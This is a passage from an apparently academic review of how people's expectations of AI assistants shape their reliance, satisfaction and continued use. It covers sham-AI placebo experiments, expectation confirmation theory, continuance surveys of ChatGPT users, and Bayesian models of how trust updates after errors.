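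But the effect is not reliable. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) describes another deception-detection experiment, in which neither guidelines nor an accuracy statement significantly increased trust in the machine's predictions. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that familiar analogies could improve people's understanding of an accuracy figure, but this did not necessarily improve their reliance or the results they achieved with the AI.

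### AI that was not there

Some experimenters go further and tell participants that an AI is helping them when there is no AI. They borrow the idea from medicine, where a sugar pill can make patients feel better because they expect it to. If participants perform better when they believe they have an AI's help, the belief must be responsible.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people 20 scrambled words to solve. One group knew they had no assistance. Another believed a system would make the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after successes. A third believed an AI was reading their heart rate and emotions through a webcam and adjusting the difficulty to suit them. In fact, everyone had the same puzzles in random order. The researchers recruited 369 people and analysed 255, after excluding many who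 failed questions about the instructions.

Only the simpler story, about adjustment after mistakes, clearly raised people's expectations of how well they would do, but it did not improve their results. The group told this story solved 71% of the puzzles, the same as the group with no assistance, and the webcam group solved 68%.

In a second experiment, 100 new people each attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, and the researchers analysed the results of 75 participants. Before each set, participants predicted their score. They expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it, but solved about 24 in both cases, so the false belief happened to make their predictions more accurate. Kosch and colleagues estimated that the data favoured "no effect on performance" over "some effect" by 7.7 to 1. Participants still rated their performance higher with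 the AI afterwards, though they could not know how they would have done on the same puzzles without it.

Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected a larger benefit from the AI tended to perform better with it, relative to how they did without it (a correlation of 0.28). They take this as partial support for expectations affecting performance, but there are other explanations. For example, people who did the AI condition second had already practised on 40 puzzles, which could have raised both their prediction and their score. If higher expectations improved performance, the average score should have risen when the average expectation did.

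In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to lower expectations as well as raise them. On each trial, they showed participants a letter for a twentieth of a second and asked which of two letters it was. Half of the 64 participants read that an AI system had improved performance and reduced stress in earlier users. The others read that it had reduced performance and increased stress, and that it was untested and unreliable. Everyone did 200 trials with the AI supposedly adjusting the pace and 200 with it supposedly switched off.

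The negative description did not have the intended effect. Participants in both groups expected to do better with the AI, and the scores they predicted did not clearly differ between groups. Kloft and colleagues call this an AI performance bias and argue that general beliefs about AI outweighed the description.

Their follow-up suggests that inattention was part of the reason. They gave the negative description to 95 people online and analysed data from 90. Participants who could continue whether or not they had understood the description expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI than without it. Those who first had to answer questions about it correctly expected only about 3 more, which was indistinguishable from no benefit, although they were still mildly optimistic about their speed and overall performance. Warnings therefore had some effect on people who took them in. The follow-up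 measured expectations but not actual performance, so it can't show whether lowering expectations would have affected performance.

In the laboratory experiment, people responded slightly faster (604 milliseconds against 611) and slightly more accurately (90.1% against 89.4%) when they believed the AI was on. Kloft and colleagues fitted a statistical model to every key press and could distinguish both differences from zero. They also fitted a model of decision-making in which people gather evidence until they have enough to answer, and estimated that participants gathered it faster with the supposed AI.

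This is the best evidence here that belief in an AI can improve performance, but it is weak. The gain in speed was only 0.12 standard deviations, too small for a simple comparison of the 58 participants' average times to distinguish from chance. Only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed in the AI when asked afterwards, and the effect was no stronger in them than in the others. If expecting help caused the gain, one would expect believers to gain more.

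The most recent of these experiments studied AI washing, as when companies sell computer mice as "AI-assisted" although the AI does nothing for the pointer. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students use the same mouse three times: once as an ordinary mouse, once with software that supposedly predicted and corrected their movements, and once with a fake sensor that supposedly adjusted the mouse to their heart rate and perspiration.

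The students clicked on targets that varied in width and distance. Fitts' law, a standard model of pointing, gives the difficulty of each movement as log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. A target 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of log₂(16), or 4 bits. Throughput is the difficulty divided by the time taken. If the width is adjusted for how widely a person's clicks scatter, throughput combines speed and accuracy in one number.

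Students expected to do much better with the supposed AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their expected performance 5.6 in each AI condition and 3.6 with the ordinary mouse. But their throughput was 5.5 bits per second with the ordinary mouse and 5.6 with each supposed AI. Error rates and workload ratings were also similar, and usability ratings were, if anything, lower with the sensor. In interviews, many students still described the mouse with the predictive software as smoother or faster, and no student suspected deception.

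Sham experiments mostly test performance rather than reliance, because participants have no advice to accept or output to check. The few findings on choices are mixed. von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller in which calling a standard statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they followed its advice. Kloft and colleagues cite work by Villa and others in which people with high expectations of a sham AI tended to take greater risks than people without a sham AI.

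### Why the results conflict

The results of the monitoring experiments conflict most sharply for aids that were right 90% of the time. Madhavan and Wiegmann found that the label had no effect, while Mayer and colleagues found that students relied more on an aid that was described favourably. Mayer and colleagues attribute the difference to task load. Participants in Madhavan and Wiegmann's luggage experiment made one decision at a time and could notice how often the aid was right. Participants in the warehouse experiment were busy with barcodes, so they learned less about the aid and had to rely on its description.

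Task load can't be the whole explanation, because Barg-Walkow and Rogers also gave participants two tasks at once and found few differences in use. Too small a change in expectations doesn't explain their result either. Their highest and lowest statements were 30 points apart, and participants' initial expectations matched them, while the descriptions in Mayer and colleagues' first experiment produced forecasts only 24 points apart.

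The wording may matter for a reason other than vagueness. A percentage only forecasts performance, while the warehouse descriptions also gave people reasons to respect the company. Students may have relied on the aid because an established firm had tested it, however accurate they expected it to be. This would also fit the group told about error types, who forecast high performance but relied little on the aid. A direct test would compare a bare percentage with a company history that produces the same forecast, but no experiment has yet done this.

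Descriptions can change people's views of a system even when they don't mention its competence. In an experiment published in 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people that a mental-health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, although everyone used the same chatbot. People who believed that it cared about them rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Fewer than half of those told that it was manipulative believed it, and Kloft and colleagues had similar difficulty lowering expectations. Participants were rating a conversation, so their ratings don't show whether they would have followed the chatbot's advice.

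However, stated accuracy did affect how often Yin and colleagues' participants changed their predictions. The difference in tasks may explain the different results. Someone who makes a prediction and then sees a model disagree has to decide which is more likely to be right, and the model's stated accuracy helps them judge that. Someone monitoring an aid also has to consider how much checking it would disrupt their other task. They may leave an aid they doubt unchecked if checking is disruptive, or check one they think well of if checking is easy.

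The amount of feedback probably matters too. Madhavan's participants learned after every image whether they had been right, and the description affected their agreement with "no knife" verdicts only when the aid was less accurate. Kosch and colleagues' participants had no comparable way to find out whether the AI had helped, and they still believed it had. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the experiments also differed in many other ways. Yin and colleagues come closest to a proper test because they varied claims and observed performance together. They found that the effect of one could depend on the other.

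If descriptions mainly affect the first few minutes of use, that could reconcile several of the findings. In the luggage experiment, people's preference for the "expert" faded as they saw its errors. An effect that lasted 20 minutes would also have been easy to miss in a four-day experiment. The warehouse figures fit this explanation less well, because the gap between the two descriptions had barely narrowed after 20 minutes and was still 10.5 points in the third block.

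These explanations cannot be tested closely with so few participants. In the warehouse experiment, 20 students received each description, and reliance within a group had a standard deviation of about 24 points. The first-block difference of 17.5 points between the favourable and unfavourable descriptions therefore has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 2 to 33 points. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is 16 times the square of the standard deviation, divided by the square of the difference to be detected. By this rule, an experimenter would need about 370 people per description to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point effect on reliance.

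## How met and unmet expectations affect satisfaction and continued use

The experiments in the last section mostly measured what people did in sessions that researchers had set up. Outside the laboratory, people can stop using an assistant whenever they like, and whether they come back may depend on how it compared with their expectations. Marketing researchers have studied this question for decades because companies want to know why customers buy again. Their main theory is expectation confirmation theory, which information-systems researchers later adapted to software.

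### Satisfaction as a comparison

In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, Oliver (1980) proposed that satisfaction depends on what customers expected and on how far the product exceeded or fell short of it. Satisfaction then affects their attitude to the product and their intention to buy it again. Oliver found support for this in a two-stage field study of people who did and did not get a flu shot.

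Let E be the user's expectation, P the performance they perceive, D the disconfirmation and S their satisfaction. In its simplest form, the theory is

S = b₀ + b₁E + b₂D

where b₀ is a constant and the weights b₁ and b₂ are usually positive. If disconfirmation is simply the gap between perceived performance and expectation, then D = P − E, and substituting this gives

S = b₀ + (b₁ − b₂)E + b₂P

Among people who perceive the same performance, a high expectation raises satisfaction if b₁ is larger than b₂ and lowers it if b₂ is larger. Researchers call the first effect assimilation, because satisfaction moves towards the expectation, and they call the second effect contrast.

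For example, suppose Ines and Paul both rate an assistant's travel planning 7 out of 10. Ines expected 9, so her disconfirmation is −2. Paul expected 5, so his is +2. The table shows their satisfaction for three invented pairs of weights, with b₀ = 3.

| Weights | Ines (expected 9) | Paul (expected 5) |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ = 0.6, b₂ = 0.3 (assimilation) | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| b₁ = 0.5, b₂ = 0.5 (no net effect) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
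| b₁ = 0.3, b₂ = 0.6 (contrast) | 4.5 | 5.7 |

The assistant falls short of Ines's expectation in every row, yet in the top row she is still the more satisfied of the two.

The example assumes that both users perceive the same performance, but expectations can also change how good the performance seems. Suppose an impartial judge would rate the planning Q, and each user's rating P lies a fraction a of the way from Q to their expectation E. Then P = (1 − a)Q + aE, and the total weight on expectation becomes b₁ − (1 − a)b₂. With the weights in the bottom row and a = 0.5, this total is zero, so Ines and Paul would be equally satisfied. Ines would also rate the planning higher than Paul would, although both received the same service.

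The algebra is only approximate when researchers ask people directly whether a product was better or worse than expected, because the answers need not equal P − E. The same pair of weights also may not fit everyone. *An Extended Perspective on the Antecedents of Satisfaction* reports a large field study in which the relationships among expectations, disconfirmation and satisfaction differed between satisfied and dissatisfied consumers.

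### Testing the competing models

Subtracting expectations (E) from perceived performance (P) and testing whether the difference predicts satisfaction can give misleading results. The difference score treats someone who expected 9 and got 9 like someone who expected 2 and got 2. It can also predict satisfaction when expectations have no effect. Suppose satisfaction depends only on perceived performance, and expectations vary as much as perceived performance but are uncorrelated with it. P − E will still have a correlation of 0.71 with satisfaction because it includes P.

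Polynomial regression avoids this by keeping the two measurements separate:

S = c₀ + c₁E + c₂P + c₃E² + c₄EP + c₅P²

The difference score is the special case in which c₁ = −c₂ and the last three coefficients are zero, so researchers can test whether it fits their data rather than assume it does. They can also plot the result as a surface, with satisfaction as the height above a grid of expectations and perceived performance. The surface along the line E = P shows whether people are happier when a high expectation is met than when a low one is. Comparing the two sides of that line shows whether falling short of expectations lowers satisfaction more than exceeding them by the same amount raises it. Venkatesh and Goyal (2010), in *Expectation Disconfirmation and Technology Adoption*, applied this method to people's reactions to new technology.

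Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal (2014), in *Expectation Confirmation in Information Systems Research*, used it to compare six models. They collected data from 1,113 participants at two points in time and examined how expected and experienced usefulness related to satisfaction, intention to use the software and use itself. The six models make different predictions:

- Under assimilation, higher expectations lead to better outcomes.
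- Under contrast, people penalise software that falls short and reward software that exceeds expectations.
- Under generalised negativity, any mismatch makes the outcome worse, even a pleasant surprise.
- Under assimilation-contrast, people overlook small gaps and judge the software close to what they expected, but they react against large gaps.
- Under the experiences-only model, expectations make no difference.
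- Under the expectations-only model, experiences make no difference.

The assimilation-contrast model explained the data best. If it is right, someone who expected a performance of 8 may treat a 7 as roughly what they expected, while someone who expected a 10 feels let down. For a fixed performance, satisfaction would fall as expectations rise from very low, then rise as expectations approach the performance, then fall again once expectations far exceed it. The curve changes direction twice, so its equation needs at least a cubic term.

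This could explain why earlier researchers disagreed, since some may have studied small gaps and others large ones. However, the model doesn't specify in advance how large a gap must be before people react against it, so it can accommodate either result. The direction of the gap may matter as well as its size. In *Expectation Confirmation in Technology Use* (2012), the same three researchers combined assimilation-contrast with prospect theory, in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains.

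Nancy Lankton and Harrison McKnight found that the theory explained satisfaction better when it included perceived performance. With Jason Thatcher, they later extended the theory to trust in technology. In the extended model, people begin with expectations about how trustworthy a technology will be, and their experience of it affects whether they are willing to depend on it.

### An assistant described as a toddler

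People in a field study bring their own expectations. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) instead tried to change expectations by randomly assigning US adults different descriptions of a travel-planning bot. Four groups each read that the bot was modelled after one of four figures: a trained professional travel assistant, a shrewd travel executive, an inexperienced teenager or a toddler. A fifth group read no description. The professional and the executive suggest high competence, while the professional and the toddler suggest warmth.

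Participants rated how usable and how warm they expected the bot to be, then planned a holiday from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris by text chat. One of five customer-support workers played the bot, searching a prepared database of flights and hotels without knowing which description the participant had read. Khadpe and colleagues excluded 13 people who suspected the bot was a person and analysed data from 140.

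In a separate experiment, 80 new people each read one of the four descriptions and, without using the bot, rated how willing they would be to try it. The table shows the average ratings from both experiments on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | High-competence descriptions | Low-competence descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to try the bot (separate group) | 2.95 | 1.50 |
| Expected usability, before use | 3.10 | 2.41 |
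| Perceived usability, after use | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Intention to keep using the bot | 3.42 | 4.25 |
| Willingness to cooperate with the bot | 3.69 | 4.39 |

A description that suggested competence made people more willing to try the bot but less willing to keep using it. Khadpe and colleagues interpret this as contrast, arguing that people are less forgiving of a system they expect to be competent. But on average, the bot exceeded expectations in both groups, though by less in the high-competence group, which had read that the bot was like a professional. Usability ratings rose by about half a point in that group and by 1.6 points in the low-competence group.

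People who read a warm description of the bot were more willing to cooperate with it afterwards (4.23 against 3.85) and wrote more in the chat, but they were not detectably more likely to say they would keep using it. The level of competence described made no detectable difference to the kinds of words people used.

Another experiment tested five warm characters: the toddler, a middle schooler, a young student, a recent graduate and the trained professional. The average intention to keep using the bot was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for the young student, 3.45 for the recent graduate and 3.35 for the professional. Khadpe and colleagues describe this as a steady decline, but only the toddler differed detectably from any of the others. Willingness to cooperate didn't decline steadily either. It was lowest for the middle schooler (3.52) and slightly higher for the professional (3.87). With about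 20 people per description, the experiment could easily have missed a modest trend. The toddler may also have scored higher simply because people found a travel agent modelled on a toddler funny.

Kosch and colleagues' participants believed that a sham AI had helped them, which looks more like assimilation. They had no way to check, so their expectations may have shaped their judgment, whereas Khadpe and colleagues' participants could see whether the bot had found them a suitable hotel. If this explanation is right, assimilation should be strongest where quality is hardest to judge, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to establish it.

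These results don't mean that companies should describe their assistants as incompetent. The participants who chatted with the bot had to use it whatever they thought of the description. In ordinary life, many people who read that an assistant is like a toddler would never try it, so they would never be pleasantly surprised. The bot was also as capable as a trained person, and Khadpe and colleagues didn't test what happens when an assistant fails at the task.

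### From satisfaction to continued use

Bhattacherjee (2001), in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance*, adapted Oliver's theory to explain why people continue to use software after they have first accepted it. The model has four parts: confirmation, perceived usefulness, satisfaction and intention to continue. Five paths connect them:

- Confirmation increases perceived usefulness. A traveller whose itinerary turns out better than expected concludes that the assistant will help with later trips.
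- Confirmation increases satisfaction, as in Oliver's theory.
- Perceived usefulness increases satisfaction, because people like tools that help them.
- Satisfaction increases the intention to continue.
- Perceived usefulness also increases the intention to continue directly. Someone may keep using an assistant they find irritating because it saves them an hour.

The model leaves out people's expectations before use and the performance they perceived, on the assumption that confirmation already reflects both. It does include perceived usefulness, which is an expectation about future benefits, but people form it after using the software. Researchers can therefore test the whole model without measuring prior expectations.

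Bhattacherjee tested the model by sending a survey to 1,000 randomly chosen online-banking customers of one bank, and 122 replied. The data supported all five paths, and the model explained 41% of the variation in customers' intention to continue using online banking. Vedadi and Warkentin (2016), in *Continuance Intention on Using Mobile Banking Applications*, repeated the test with 256 US students who used mobile banking and also found support for all five paths. Their model explained 67% of the variation in intention to continue.

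Part of that improvement may come from how Vedadi and Warkentin prepared the data. After removing careless responses, they also removed 71 of the remaining 327 respondents because their combinations of answers were unusual. Removing people who don't fit a pattern tends to make it look stronger. The students had also used mobile banking for three years on average, so they had to remember what they first expected of it to say whether it had met those expectations.

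### Surveys of people who use generative AI

Researchers have since applied Bhattacherjee's model to chat assistants, usually with students or teachers, and report the strength of each path as a standardised coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.5, the model predicts that a person who scores one standard deviation higher than another on the first measure will score half a standard deviation higher on the second, with the other predictors held constant.

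*Unlocking Educational Potential* (Ngo, An and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 435 students at eight Vietnamese universities who had used ChatGPT for at least three months. *Understanding Continuance Intention of Generative AI in Education* (Jung and Jo, 2025) surveyed 282 university students in Korean. *The impact of coercive, normative, and mimetic Stress* (Jia, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 437 teachers in China. The table compares their results with those of the two banking surveys.

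| Survey | People | Confirmation to usefulness | Usefulness to satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacherjee | 122 bank customers | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Vedadi and Warkentin | 256 students | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Ngo and colleagues | 435 students | 0.67 | −0.02 |
| Jung and Jo | 282 students | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Jia and colleagues | 437 teachers | 0.63 | 0.47 |

In all five surveys, people who said the technology had met or exceeded their expectations (confirmation) also tended to call it useful. The link between usefulness and satisfaction varied much more. Jia and colleagues found that satisfaction was more strongly linked to usefulness (0.47) than to confirmation (0.32), whereas Jung and Jo found that it was far more strongly linked to confirmation (0.75) than to usefulness (0.14).

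Ngo and colleagues found no link from usefulness to satisfaction and concluded that students can find ChatGPT useful without being satisfied with it. They cite two earlier studies with the same result, and Bhattacherjee himself left this link out of a later version of the model. However, their data are weak evidence that no link exists. The published test statistic implies a margin of error of about ±0.44, so the true coefficient could be moderately large, whether positive or negative.

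The paths that Ngo and colleagues report are also hard to reconcile with their table of correlations, where satisfaction correlates at 0.73 with usefulness and 0.57 with confirmation. An ordinary regression based on those correlations would give usefulness a weight of about 0.61 and confirmation about 0.21, but the published coefficients are −0.02 for usefulness and 0.96 for confirmation. Usefulness and satisfaction clearly go together in this survey, but the correlations and the published paths give different estimates of how much usefulness and confirmation each contribute to satisfaction.

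This is difficult partly because people may not distinguish much between the concepts. In Jung and Jo's survey, confirmation and satisfaction correlated at 0.86. Someone who likes ChatGPT may agree with every favourable statement about it, whether about its usefulness, their satisfaction or their earlier expectations.

The confirmation questions are part of the problem. In three of the four, Ngo and colleagues asked whether ChatGPT had exceeded expectations, for example by offering more advantages than the student had expected. In only one did they ask whether it had confirmed what the student expected. So a student who expected excellent answers and got them could score lower on confirmation than one who expected little and got passable answers, even though the first student's expectations were more accurate.

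Students who say that ChatGPT did better than expected may have started with low expectations or received excellent help, and a high confirmation score doesn't show which. Jung and Jo recommend that teachers set realistic expectations to increase satisfaction. This may be good advice, but they didn't measure what students expected beforehand or test whether changing those expectations would help.

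All three surveys of generative AI also collected their questionnaire data only once, so the arrows in the model are assumptions about what causes what. Bhattacherjee's original model directly links each pair among confirmation, usefulness and satisfaction. A version in which satisfaction increases perceived usefulness, and both make people more likely to remember their expectations as having been met, would therefore fit the data exactly as well. Surveying people before and after use, as Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal did, would help to separate these possibilities.

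Some researchers ask about expectations before people use an AI system. For *Decoding the duality of GAI anthropomorphism and its joint effects* (2025), interviewers asked 15 people what they expected of ChatGPT and, after it had succeeded and failed, whether they intended to keep using it. These interviews can suggest how people respond to failure, but 15 people are too few to estimate how strong the effect is.

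The surveys also measure whether people say they will continue, not whether they do. In Jung and Jo's survey, people intended to continue partly because others thought they should (coefficient 0.26, compared with 0.35 for satisfaction). Jia and colleagues found that teachers' intentions were related to official pressure (0.12), professional norms (0.18) and colleagues' example (0.21). One teacher they interviewed said that people sometimes try AI because it is fashionable but don't all keep using it regularly.

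Even data on actual use would not substitute for measuring satisfaction. In *Does frequency of use enhance ChatGPT user satisfaction?*, Colombari, Marimon and Mas-Machuca (2026) analysed data from 12,295 ChatGPT users. They found that frequency of use did not reliably predict satisfaction after accounting for what people thought ChatGPT could do and whether they preferred help from AI to help from a person. Someone may use an assistant every day because they like it or because their job requires it.

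Most of the students and teachers in these surveys already used generative AI. People who had tried it and given up in disappointment were less likely to take part. The surveys can compare more and less satisfied users, but they may miss many of the people whose expectations were least met.

### Satisfied users and wrong answers

In the theory, P is the performance that users perceive. This makes sense for a restaurant meal, because the customer is the best judge of whether they enjoyed it. It makes less sense for an assistant that answers factual questions, since users often ask because they don't know the answer. Oliver's flu inoculation has the same problem, since someone who stays healthy all winter can't tell whether they would have caught flu without it.

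Suppose an assistant gives Ines and Paul the opening hours of the same 20 museums and gets four wrong. Both expected 90% to be right. Ines visits a few of the museums and finds one closed, so as far as she knows, 95% of the answers were right, which is better than she expected. Paul looks up all 20 in advance, finds the four errors and concludes that only 80% were right. The theory predicts that Ines will be more satisfied and more likely to use the assistant again, although she overestimates its accuracy. A later section covers how unchecked errors inflate perceived accuracy.

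Continued use is also different from reliance on any particular answer. Several of the teachers whom Jia and colleagues interviewed kept using AI but didn't take its answers on trust. One used it for ideas and always checked the information herself. Another, who had less intention to continue, objected that checking everything might mean AI saved no time. A teacher who copied every answer into a lesson without reading it could give the same survey responses as the one who checked, because the survey covers satisfaction and intentions, not what people do with a wrong answer.

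## How users revise their beliefs after successes and errors

Suppose a traveller expects an assistant to be right about 90% of museum opening hours, and the first museum it tells her is open turns out to be closed. Her estimate should fall, but how far depends on how confident she was in it. This one error should lower the estimate a lot if 90% was a guess, but barely change it if she had already checked hundreds of the assistant's answers.

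### How far one error should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a standard for judging how people react. Let m be the traveller's estimate before the first result, and let f be the result, which is 1 if the assistant is right and 0 if it is wrong. Her estimate also has a weight, n₀, which is the number of earlier results it is worth. An estimate of 0.90 with a weight of 10 is as firm as if it rested on ten results, nine of them right. The first new result changes the estimate by

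(f − m)/(n₀ + 1)

With these numbers, an error lowers the user's estimate by 0.90/11, from 0.900 to 0.818. A user who updates at half the Bayesian rate would lower it to about 0.859. The table shows the full Bayesian change for three weights.

| Weight of a 90% estimate | After one correct answer | After one error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 88.2% |

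If a user expects an AI to be right 90% of the time, an error moves that estimate nine times as far as a correct answer does, because the error is more surprising. This holds however much weight the user gives their prior expectation. It then takes nine correct answers in a row to bring the estimate back to 90%. A user whose opinion drops after one mistake and recovers slowly may therefore be judging the AI fairly.

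*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises earlier findings that trust in automation rises after it succeeds and falls after it fails. Almost any theory predicts this pattern. To tell whether people react too much or too little, researchers need numerical estimates from users and some measure of how firmly users hold them.

### One assistant, three tasks

In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 participants each did ten items on grammar, ten on travel planning and ten on questions about pictures, for 7,200 items in all. The order of the tasks was randomised, and the AI's accuracy on them was 30%, 60% and 90%. For each item, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. Whichever they chose, they then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next item right.

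The researchers measured the weight of each person's first estimate by asking how they would rate the AI's chances if its next answer were correct, and how they would rate them if it were wrong. Someone at 70% who would move to 75% after a correct answer or to about 58% after a wrong one has a weight (n₀) of 5. For later items, the researchers used the same formula with a larger divisor, n₀ + t for the t-th result, so each new result counts for less than the one before.

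Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula prescribes. The estimated rate was 0.52 in the strictest analysis and between 0.47 and 0.49 in the others. Psychologists have found similar underreaction since the 1960s and call it conservatism.

The figure of one half is less certain than its consistency suggests. Participants moved half as far as they had guessed they would, but they may have exaggerated their reactions when they imagined a success or an error. Many also gave hypothetical answers that failed the researchers' checks for coherence, and the strictest analysis could use only 3,430 changes of estimate. Random noise in the remaining answers would make the measured rate lower than the true one. Slow updating is a reasonable reading of the data, but the true rate could well be higher than half.

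Estimating the AI's accuracy 10 points higher raised participants' odds of letting it answer by about 21%, and 10 points more confidence in their own ability lowered those odds by about 14%, each with the other held constant. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to delegate mainly by how accurate they believe the AI is.

Delegation also depended on the task. With people's estimates held constant, the odds of delegating were more than twice as high for travel planning as for grammar, and more than three times as high for picture questions. Planning an itinerary takes more work than judging whether a sentence is correct, and people may have felt less able to answer the picture questions. The study also didn't assign beliefs at random, so a liking for delegation may have led some people to report higher estimates.

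Participants who trusted automation more, or who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI, started out more optimistic about it. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting estimate 8.4 points higher, and each extra point on a scale of AI literacy with one 2.3 points higher. However, participants gave two-thirds of these estimates at the start of a second or third task, after watching the assistant answer 10 or 20 questions of another kind.

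### Whether carrying beliefs between tasks is a mistake

People whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with estimates 3.0 points higher in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues consider this carry-over irrational because a rational user would start afresh on an unrelated task. Both the size of the carry-over and the claim that it is irrational should be interpreted with caution.

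People who consistently give high estimates would produce the same pattern even if nothing carried over from one task to the next. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, an estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted an estimate 0.4 points higher at the start of the next, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But this comparison is biased downwards. Anything that raises a person's estimate at the start of the second task also tends to raise it at the end. The high estimate at the start of the second task then follows a lower one at the end of the first, and the high estimate at the end of the second is followed by a lower one at the start of the third, which looks like the opposite of carry-over.

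The random order of the tasks provides better evidence, because chance decided which accuracy a person met first. For every 10 points of difference in the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task, people's next starting estimate differed by 0.9 points. Having just done the 90% task rather than the 30% task would thus raise the next starting estimate by about 5 points. Experience on one task carried over to the next, but by much less than the headline figure might suggest. Because people's estimates moved less than the actual accuracy did, a 10-point change in their estimate on one task must have carried over as somewhat more than 0.9 points.

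Users who learn how well an assistant does one task should probably revise their estimate of how well it does others, unless they know the abilities are unrelated. The same company built the assistant for all its tasks, and an assistant that does badly at one may be a weak product generally. Suppose a user thinks that accuracy on grammar and accuracy on travel vary equally across assistants, with a correlation of 0.3. If the assistant's grammar accuracy turns out to be 10 points higher than expected, the user should raise the estimate for travel by 3 points. With a correlation of 0.6, the increase should be 6 points.

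Among people who had finished the previous task with the same estimate of the AI's accuracy, starting estimates for the three new tasks differed by less than 3 points, although the AI's real accuracy differed by 60. Participants evidently did not know which tasks would be hard for the AI. Without that knowledge, a general impression of the assistant is a sensible starting point, and carrying it over does harm mainly when users are slow to give it up as results on the new task come in.

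A better test of irrationality would compare related tasks with unrelated ones, but Biswas and colleagues used only one set of three tasks. Vafa and colleagues' work on the human generalization function showed that people do make such distinctions between single questions. Some evidence suggests that impressions also spread beyond one product. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. In another experiment they cite, people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AIs in general, and they generalised more about AIs than about humans. These effects are harder to justify than generalising about the same assistant, because one failure is weaker evidence about a different company's system.

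### When the system's accuracy changes

The Bayesian formula above assumes that the system's accuracy stays the same. If accuracy can change, as it does when a company updates an assistant, users should give more weight to recent results because old ones become less relevant.

In a study by Jack Hutchinson and colleagues, students classified ships in a simulated maritime task with help from an automated adviser. After every ship, they learned whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right about the next. In the first experiment, over the first 40 ships, the adviser was right about 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. Its accuracy then changed without warning to 75% for both groups for the remaining 80 ships. On average, students' estimates followed the adviser's real accuracy in each of the experiments, but they lagged behind it and never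 fully caught up. Whether the adviser had just been right or wrong also had a large effect on the next estimate.

A simple rule that produces this behaviour is

new estimate = old estimate + α(f − old estimate)

where α is a fixed learning rate. With α = 0.1, an error takes a 90% estimate down to 81%, whether it is the first result or the hundredth. Under the Bayesian formula with a starting weight of 10, an error on the hundredth result would lower a 90% estimate by only 0.8 points. Someone who follows the fixed-rate rule therefore reacts about as strongly as a Bayesian at first and far more strongly later on.

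A slightly more complicated version fitted the students' estimates best. In it, a person keeps one estimate that changes slowly and another that changes quickly, and normally reports the slow one. When the two move far apart, as they do after a run of surprising results, the person switches to reporting the fast one. If so, the same user could largely ignore an isolated mistake but change their mind abruptly after several.

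People varied a great deal, however. Among students whose estimates clearly favoured one explanation, the share best described as not learning at all ranged from 7% to 47% across conditions. The Bayesian formula with fixed accuracy best described no more than 9% in any condition. An average rate like the one Biswas and colleagues found can therefore hide large differences between people, although most participants in that study did update too little by the Bayesian standard.

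Two experiments on deepfakes (realistic fake media made with AI) connect changing beliefs to reliance. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), a large online sample tried to spot deepfakes with an AI's advice. Some people saw the advice while deciding and others saw it after making a first judgment. The advice improved detection equally in both cases. A computational model of their decisions indicated that willingness to agree with the AI changed during the task as trust changed, and that this trust depended on how capable they expected the AI to be. This conclusion depends on the model being accurate, whereas Biswas and colleagues asked people for a forecast before each choice. *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2025) varied the AI's performance for 400 people, who adjusted their dependence on it according to the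 risk they perceived and the predictions it gave.

### Expecting perfection

Slow updating seems to conflict with an older finding that people lose trust in a machine after seeing it fail. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked at slides of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

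An earlier series of experiments at the same university, with nearly 275 students, had suggested a reason. Students favoured automated aids over human ones in questionnaires, but were more likely to ignore the automated aids' help during the task. The researchers attributed this to the perfect automation schema, a combination of high expectations of machines and little forgiveness when they fail. People know that humans make mistakes, so a human adviser's error surprises them less.

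Explaining why the aid might err prevented the distrust in the 2003 experiments, but it also increased reliance, even when the aid didn't deserve it. A user who knows the cause of an error can treat it as a special case. If the aid sometimes errs in poor light, a mistake on a dark slide is little reason to doubt it on a bright one. But the user can also use the explanation to excuse mistakes that ought to count. In Mayer and colleagues' warehouse study, participants who heard what kinds of error their aid could make relied on it less than those who heard that it was proven. Explaining why errors happen may increase reliance, while describing what they look like may reduce it.

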